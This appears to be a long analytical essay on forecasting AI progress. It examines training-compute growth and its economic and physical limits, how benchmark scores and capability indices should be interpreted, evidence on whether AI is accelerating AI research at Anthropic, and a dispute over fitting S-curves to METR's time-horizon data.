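Training compute equals spending times computation per dollar, so its growth factor should be the product of theirs. Multiplying 3.5 for spending by 1.49 for computation per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. Most of the growth in training compute therefore comes from spending more money, and only a small part from better chips.

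Installed compute has been growing faster than chip sales because sales surged about sixfold in 2023. If sales now keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in installed compute must slow towards 2.5-fold too, since recent purchases make up most of the total. That growth had already slowed to about threefold in 2025.

Computation per dollar has grown unevenly. It rose at only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who extrapolated from either period alone would have been badly wrong about the other.

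### The trend that slowed

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, had used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. OpenAI expected cost to end this growth eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". At the reported rate, those limits were about five years away, since $5 million growing 11.5-fold a year reaches $1 trillion in that time.

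Less than two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that such rapid growth could not last. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, estimated what the largest training run would cost at Google's cloud prices if the trend continued. It would cost as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US output by May 2027. When costs grow this fast, even a tenfold error in the price shifts the date by less than a year.

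They also considered the supply of chips. If the old trend had continued to the end of 2025, one model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

Growth had already slowed by the time they wrote. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line gave for its release date, and only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used two and a half years earlier. Growth then picked up again, at a lower rate. Researchers found a doubling time of 5.7 months when they fitted a trend to the whole period from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI puts growth at 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and its dashboard gives fivefold a year since 2020.

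Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. OpenAI included results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and critics have pointed out that this rule favours a steep line. But the old trend would have failed under any of these selection rules. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Extending the trend line that Lohn and Musser used to that month gives about 4 × 10²⁹, roughly 900 times that estimate.

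A forecast that started from AlphaGo Zero would have been about 50,000 times too high, because AlphaGo Zero was far above the line fitted through all the models. Companies may have trained larger models than Grok 4 without disclosing it. If one of those models used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, both errors would shrink by a factor of ten but still be enormous.

Lohn and Musser were right that the growth rate could not last, but too pessimistic about what would replace it. They expected researchers to rely less on scale and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from their research centre at Georgetown University, later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. Yet Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, a growth rate of about 4.2-fold a year. A forecaster who took the lull between 2017 and 2020 for the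 top of an S-curve would not have predicted this growth.

### Growth that outruns the economy

Lohn and Musser use a form of input accounting, in which the forecaster projects the inputs to a trend until one runs out. An input that grows faster than the economy takes a rising share of it, and that share cannot exceed 100%, so the input's growth must eventually slow. The calculation gives the latest possible date for the slowdown, which may well come earlier.

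The cost of the largest run has to be estimated. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If it runs at a third of that speed for four years, it performs about 4 × 10²² operations, so training Grok 4 took about 12,000 chip lifetimes. At $28,000 each, those chips cost about $340 million. Servers, buildings and electricity bring the total to perhaps $500 million.

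Let C be the cost of the run, W the world's annual output, and g and w the factors by which each grows in a year. The number of years until the run costs 1% of world output is

ln(0.01W/C) / ln(g/w)

In mid-2025, C was about $500 million and W about $117 trillion. With g at 3.5 and w at 1.05, the answer is 6.4 years, which falls around the end of 2031. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

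| Assumption changed | Date at which the largest run costs 1% of world output |
|---|---|
| None | end of 2031 |
| The largest run in mid-2025 cost $5 billion | start of 2030 |
| Costs grow 2.5-fold a year | mid-2034 |
| Costs double every year | mid-2037 |
| World output grows 20% a year | late 2032 |

The growth rate of costs matters most. The last row shows that even a fourfold acceleration of world growth would delay the limit by less than a year. This is relevant because people sometimes argue that AI could pay for its own expansion by speeding up the economy.

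The limit is probably closer than the first row suggests. A nine-month run uses less than a fifth of its chips' working life, but someone has to buy the whole cluster first. Its price would reach 1% of world output by about mid-2030.

Total AI investment is much closer to such limits than the cost of any single training run. Epoch AI expected it to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing at 70% a year, it would reach nearly 6% of world output in 2030.

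Training compute would keep growing even if the cost of the largest run could grow only as fast as the economy, at 5% a year. Computation per dollar would still improve by about 49% a year, so training compute would grow 1.56-fold a year and double every 19 months instead of every five. Growth would slow sharply without stopping at a fixed ceiling, as happened with clock speeds after 2004.

### Five proposed limits

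In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked whether fourfold annual growth could last until the end of the decade. It looked at power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays inside a training computation, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that such a run would be 10,000 times the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Starting from Grok 4, fivefold annual growth would reach that size in early 2029, and threefold growth by about the end of 2030.

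Electrical power was one of the two biggest obstacles in that analysis. Meta's largest Llama 3 training run had drawn about 27 megawatts, so a run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts if nothing else changed. The analysis assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double their output, and runs would last three times as long, which reduced the requirement to about 5.6 gigawatts. Later estimates are similar. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported a projection of 9 gigawatts for the leading machine in June 2030. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest runs in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

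So far, builders have been able to get the electricity they need. The largest sites were approaching one gigawatt in November 2026, and developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 9 gigawatts in 2029 and reach about 20 by mid-2030. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, so a 20-gigawatt site would cost about $760 billion. That is more than the nearly $700 billion that all the big cloud companies together were expected to invest in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so a builder might well run out of money before electricity runs short.

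The supply of chips is tighter. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for model-generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Memory makes up 63% of chip makers' component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. But production can still jump. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled within one quarter of 2026.

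A shortage of chips would limit a company's total compute before it limited any single training run. Training Grok 4 used only about 0.3% of the computation that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could do in a year, so a developer could keep enlarging its biggest run by taking chips from other work. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at that time. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would require AI investment to more than double every year.

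Capital was not one of the four constraints in the 2024 analysis, but it is now a serious candidate for a fifth. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its share before the boom. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding, so growth would depend partly on whether lenders and investors were willing to fund it.

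Spending on compute was still rising in November. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) put the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. An August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That judgement covers the next year or two, so it doesn't conflict with the calculations above, which reach their limit around 2030.

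Training data may run short sooner. Longterm Wiki summarises an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. A rough check puts the date near the middle of that range. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Under a common rule for efficient training, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the text needed grows 2.2-fold. At that rate, a developer starting from 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in early 2028. This limit is less firm than the others because developers can reuse text, add images and video, or use models to generate practice problems. It is uncertain how well those substitutes work at such a scale.

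The time that a run can take has the clearest ceiling. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A simple model shows why. A developer with a fixed finishing date must choose its chips and algorithms when the run begins, so a run of T years starts with technology that is T years old. If technology improves at a continuous rate r, the value of the run is proportional to

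T × e^(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. If chips and algorithms together improve fourfold a year, r is 1.39 and the best length is just under nine months.

Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Once they do, training compute would grow 3.6-fold (5 divided by 1.4) instead of fivefold, given the same growth in chips and performance. To make up the difference, developers would have to add chips faster than before, and chips are already scarce.

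Epoch AI's publications disagree about the combined effect of these limits. *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment and energy will probably continue to 2030, though a change in investors' mood, strict regulation or a supply bottleneck could end it sooner. The May 2026 analysis calls the growth in compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", and predicts that the leading companies will slow down, dominate the industry or both within a few years. Each limit alone looks passable, which supports the first view. But the limits on run length, chip supply and investment could all tighten between 2027 and 2030, and easing one often tightens another. Growth therefore looks more likely to fall to threefold or below before the end of 2030 than to stay fivefold until then.

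### Can efficiency take over?

A slowdown in hardware would matter less if developers could do more with each operation, and they have been getting better at this quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

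This estimate measures the price of running a model, which falls for several reasons. Companies may charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive. One reader of the article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, it attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms.

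The 13-fold average rate also depends on models continuing to reach higher scores, much as an envelope curve depends on new technologies. The cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when models have only just reached it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. If a shortage of compute slowed the arrival of better models, the older, slower declines would weigh more heavily in the average and lower it.

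Efficiency gains let existing hardware do more work. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. But Axios noted that usage has risen faster than costs have fallen, so companies are spending more on compute.

The main difficulty with the efficiency argument, which Lohn and Musser raised in 2022, is that algorithms were already improving while compute was growing, so efficiency gains can replace lost growth in compute only if they speed up. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and compute grows fivefold, the combined gain is 15-fold a year. If growth in compute then fell to 1.56-fold, the combined gain would be 4.7-fold, and algorithms would have to improve almost tenfold a year to restore the old pace. AI that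 does its own research might achieve that, though it would need compute for its experiments.

So efficiency gains could keep AI improving for years after hardware growth slows, but probably more slowly. A forecaster of AI capabilities should project hardware and efficiency separately and multiply the projections, as with the parts of clock speed.

### Where a slowdown would appear first

Investment plans and building sites give the earliest warning of a slowdown, because a large data centre takes about two years to build. There is already a hint of one. The largest data centre in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI calculated from a list of successive record holders that the record had been doubling every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would reach 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7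 million by then. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time will have lengthened to almost eleven months.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Sales figures from the first half of 2027 should help settle this. If annual growth stays below twofold once Rubin chips are shipping in volume, a lull will be a poor explanation for the slowdown.

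If sales slow, rental prices help to identify the cause. Rising prices would mean that factories cannot keep up with demand, and growth could recover when new ones open. Falling prices would mean that customers are losing interest, and planned data centres would probably be cancelled.

Training compute, the most widely quoted of these trends, would be among the last to show a slowdown, because leading companies no longer publish the size of their runs and Epoch AI has little data on their models after early 2025. If growth had continued at fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. Without new disclosures, outsiders cannot tell whether any company has trained a model that large.

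## Reading AI test scores and capability indices

Developers and independent groups publish test scores for most new models, so outsiders can see how the model from the largest training run performs, even though they may not know how much compute the run used. Most of these scores cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster who treats them like compute figures will misread them.

### Why test scores flatten

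If a test's tasks range from easy to very hard and the ability of AI models rises by the same amount every month, their scores will still follow an S-curve. Early models fail almost everything. The score then climbs quickly while ability passes through the range where most of the tasks lie, and slows when only the hardest are left. Any score that starts near zero and ends near 100% has to rise in roughly this way, so the curve's shape alone is not evidence of a breakthrough in the steep middle or a slowdown in AI progress near the top.

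Converting scores to log-odds removes most of this effect. If a model succeeds on a fraction f of the tasks, its odds of success are f/(1 − f), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. When a score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds grow exponentially, as the first section showed, so the log-odds rise by the same amount every month, even as the score nears the ceiling.

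Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. In log-odds, the two scores are

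ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66

ln(0.413/0.587) = −0.35

The gain is 3.31 in 13 months, or about 0.25 a month. The table shows what the score would be if that pace never changed.

| Months since October 2025 | Log-odds | Score | Gain in the last four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.7 | 2.5% | – |
| 4 | −2.6 | 7% | 4 points |
| 8 | −1.6 | 16% | 10 points |
| 12 | −0.6 | 35% | 19 points |
| 16 | 0.4 | 60% | 25 points |
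| 20 | 1.4 | 81% | 21 points |
| 24 | 2.5 | 92% | 11 points |
| 28 | 3.5 | 97% | 5 points |
| 32 | 4.5 | 99% | 2 points |

Someone who looked only at the scores would see a surge in early 2027 and a plateau in 2028, even though the underlying pace had not changed.

The table illustrates the conversion and is not a forecast. Any two points fit a straight line, so these two cannot show whether the pace was steady. The calculated pace also depends on which models the forecaster compares. Anthropic's table listed two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21%, and using either would have put the pace at 0.18 a month. Very low scores are also noisy. On a test of 200 projects, 2.5% means five successes, and luck alone could easily have made it three or eight.

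The conversion also assumes that the real limits are 0% and 100%. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets 25% right, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If g is the score from guessing and m the highest achievable score, the forecaster should first replace the raw score p with

(p − g) / (m − g)

The correction matters most when scores are near the test's ceiling. Suppose a score rises from 80% to 85% on a test where faulty questions limit it to 90%. The gain in log-odds is 0.35 uncorrected and 0.75 corrected. A forecaster who ignored the faulty questions would therefore miss more than half of the progress.

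A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. The best score on FrontierMath, for example, has reached 94%, so a better model can gain at most six points. Saturation also makes estimates based on the scores less precise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributed one model's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours to a nearly saturated set of tasks.

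### Joining many tests into one scale

Because tests saturate within years or even months, no single one can follow AI progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. They assume that the score of a model on a test is

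σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the score rises with capability. The function σ converts log-odds back into a fraction between 0 and 1, so the formula simply states that a model's log-odds on a test equal α(C − D). A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once.

A small example shows how two tests can be joined. Take α as 1 for both.

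| Model | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (log-odds 0) | close to zero |
| B | 90% (log-odds 2.2) | 20% (log-odds −1.4) |
| C | almost 100% | 60% (log-odds 0.4) |

On the easier test, B is 2.2 units above A. On the harder one, C is 1.8 units above B. So C is 4.0 units above A, although neither test could have measured that gap well. The method depends on models like B, which get informative scores on both tests.

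The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. It has no natural unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α also changes nothing. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one easy test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between models are meaningless because they depend on where the zero is set. GPT-5 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale, but at least a third higher on the original one.

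Differences do have a meaning within the statistical model. On a test with an α of 1, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the odds of success by 1.7, which raises a score from 50% to 63% or from 90% to 94%. The best available AI model had been gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

A single number hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. The newest tests also tend to get difficulty values that are too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. And the index depends on which tests people build and include. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found no clear explanation for the difference between Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's internal version. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding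 and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with one built from other tests and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This is good evidence that both indices rank the models roughly correctly, but weaker evidence about the size of the gaps between models. Two indices that both rise with every generation of models will correlate strongly even if they space those generations differently.

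### Linear or exponential?

Some critics object that no scale of AI capability has natural units, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon illustrate the problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with Epoch AI's index. Linear growth of 0.55 units a year on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth of almost eightfold a year in the time horizon.

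The spacing within an index also depends on the assumed shape of σ. Suppose a model family's score on a test goes from 50% to 90% in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next. If σ is the logistic curve, the gains are 2.2 and 2.4 in log-odds, so progress sped up slightly. If σ is the cumulative normal curve, which statisticians also often use, the gains are 1.28 and 1.04, so progress slowed. Both curves keep the scores in the same order, and they may fit the test data equally well. An index reduces this problem by measuring each model on several tests, some of which are neither too easy nor too hard for it, but can't eliminate it.

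Changing the tests can cause a similar distortion. Since 2024 researchers have built many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, the same skills developers were working on. If those tests separate recent models more sharply than the old ones separated earlier models, and the formula doesn't fully correct for this, some of the apparent acceleration will come from the tests.

Forecasts of concrete tasks largely avoid the objection. "An AI agent will complete half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027" is true or false on any scale. Forecasters still have to choose a scale for extending the trend, and different scales will give different dates. But dates can be checked, so they can choose the scale that would have given the best forecasts in the past, without deciding whether its units are natural.

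She also has to choose tasks similar to the ones she cares about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted index scores into time horizons and compared them with what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about AI use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Real projects are messier than test tasks, and some of the projects that failed may have been impossible, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, ratios this large are a strong reason not to treat an index score as a measure of useful work.

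### Testing for acceleration

A change in slope on one scale is a reason to investigate whether the pace of progress has changed. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to their index and found a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the break alone does not prove that progress sped up.

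Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is a stronger test because it scores forecasts instead of the fit to past data. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index of several mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

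| Curve | What happens to progress on the measure |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Steady pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | One jump and one change of pace |
| Straight line with at most one break | At most one change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | Pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Speeds up, depending on the fitted power |
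| Exponential | Pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI ran a rolling-origin test on every curve and compared the curves mainly on their forecast errors up to six months ahead.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, the best forecasts came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, with a jump between the lines and progress two to three times faster for reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The speed-up still appeared when Epoch AI gave every day equal weight, so more frequent releases don't explain it.

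WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line gave the best forecasts there. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have recently trained their models. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up are not independent of one another. All of them concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The overall index also includes some of the same mathematics tests. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

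The choice of curves also limits the result. None of the eight has a ceiling, and only the two with a change of pace could have shown a slowdown. Epoch AI set out to test for acceleration, and its curves suit that purpose. A forecaster who wants to know whether progress will level off would need to add S-curves.

### Inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's main finding that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios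 from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so it already included most of the faster growth that Epoch AI had found. If both results are right, progress has sped up twice.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR saw two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than its competitors' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old pace, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

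METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors. The tests behind AECI are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent changes in its slope harder to measure.

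Well-specified tasks are only part of research. Later in November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included new results on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful.

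### When AI speeds up AI research

If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the growth rate rises as capability does, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Such growth is faster than exponential, like the speed curve that Stine expected to become vertical in 1982.

Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. Suppose that each time AI doubles in capability (measured, say, by the compute that older methods would have needed to match it), it multiplies the research that gets done by s. But the easiest discoveries come first, so the next doubling takes h times as much research as the last. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of

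h / s

If s = 2 and h = 1.5, for example, each doubling takes 0.75 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Real growth would reach some limit long before then.

One possible limit is the compute needed for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so with fixed compute, research output grows with the square root of labour. If AI doubles labour alone, s falls from 2 to 1.41. That is less than h, so each doubling takes 6% longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential instead of faster.

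Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, used the same model to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. By the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make, she put the current figure at about ten times.

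That figure depends heavily on the overall pace having doubled. If the pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the same reasoning would require a little over twice as much labour before allowing for harder discoveries. Anthropic's employees gave estimates as high as 12-fold in informal polls, but METR gave those little weight because people had answered quickly. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Research output would grow by less than that because researchers do much besides coding, but in all of Kwa's models the gain from coding agents was more than twofold. He noted that some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

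Work that AI cannot yet do is another limit, because it takes up a growing share of the time as everything else gets faster. If AI made 90% of a project instantaneous, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. METR found that AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Chip supply is a slower and more visible constraint, and the previous section gave reasons to expect it to tighten before 2030.

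A period of faster-than-exponential growth doesn't rule out an S-curve. In Sandberg and colleagues' terms, the damping function H would rise above 1 for a while before falling to 0 at the ceiling. Growth would reach the ceiling sooner as a result, and data from that period would be almost no help in estimating how high the ceiling is.

METR's result fits both a single doubling of the pace of progress and the first of a series of doublings. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic's models will improve as much between October 2026 and October 2027 as they would have in two years at the old rate. If the pace doubles again over those twelve months, they will make about 2.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate. An interval as wide as the one METR reported for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8, could hardly distinguish the two cases, so to tell them apart by late 2027, a forecaster will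 need harder tests or more of the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

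## The dispute over the METR time-horizon trend

Most AI test scores stop at 100%, but METR's time horizon has no maximum, so a fixed top score could not explain a plateau. Since March 2025, METR has reported that time horizons are growing exponentially. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's figures and concluded that growth had passed its inflection point.

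### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve shows how success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the model's time horizon and t is the length of a task, the model's odds of success are

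(h/t)^β

where β describes how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the odds are even, which is the 50% time horizon. With β at 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has odds of two to one on a half-hour task (67%) and one to four on a four-hour task (20%). It succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

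METR finds the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. The accompanying paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. Extrapolating the trend, METR projected that in under five years AI agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

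### Two models that level off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve was fitted to the horizons themselves, not their logarithms, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. An inflection point in early June, at about 100 minutes, therefore implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

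Their second model treats AI capability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which learns from huge amounts of text. The other is reasoning, which developers add through further training. In simplified notation,

h = c × B × (1 + gR)

where B and R are S-curves for base ability and reasoning, and c and g are constants. For a model without reasoning, R is zero and the bracket equals 1. When Ge and colleagues fitted this model, they put the inflection of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026.

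They also proved that the product of several S-curves with equal steepness and evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially, then slows in steps, and levels off after the last inflection point. Growth slows because each curve contributes little after passing its own inflection point. With three curves, the product's growth rate falls from three times the early growth rate of a single curve to twice, then once, then almost zero.

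The theorem shows how a series of plateaus can look like one long exponential. But it assumes a fixed number of components, so the eventual plateau follows from the assumption. If new technologies keep arriving, capability follows an envelope curve instead, and the forecaster again has to ask whether another is coming. Ge and colleagues say that answering this question requires knowledge of the field, and they leave it to others.

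Their goal was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own," and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

### Why the S-curve fitted so well

As in the earlier simulated series, fitting raw values gives the largest ones the most influence. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting a horizon of zero for the first GPT-4, when the actual figure was 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. The growth before 2024 therefore hardly affects the fit, and the inflection date depends on a handful of models from 2025.

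The time horizons of those models show little sign of a bend. The horizon rose by 53 minutes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Grok 4 in July, and by 64 minutes over the next four and a half months, to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The apparent slowing depends on o3 and GPT-5, whose horizons were somewhat above a straight line through the other three.

The result also depends on where the sample ends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 that December, about seven weeks before the date on the preprint. If Opus 4.5 had been the last point, the rise since Grok 4 would have been 180 minutes instead of 64.

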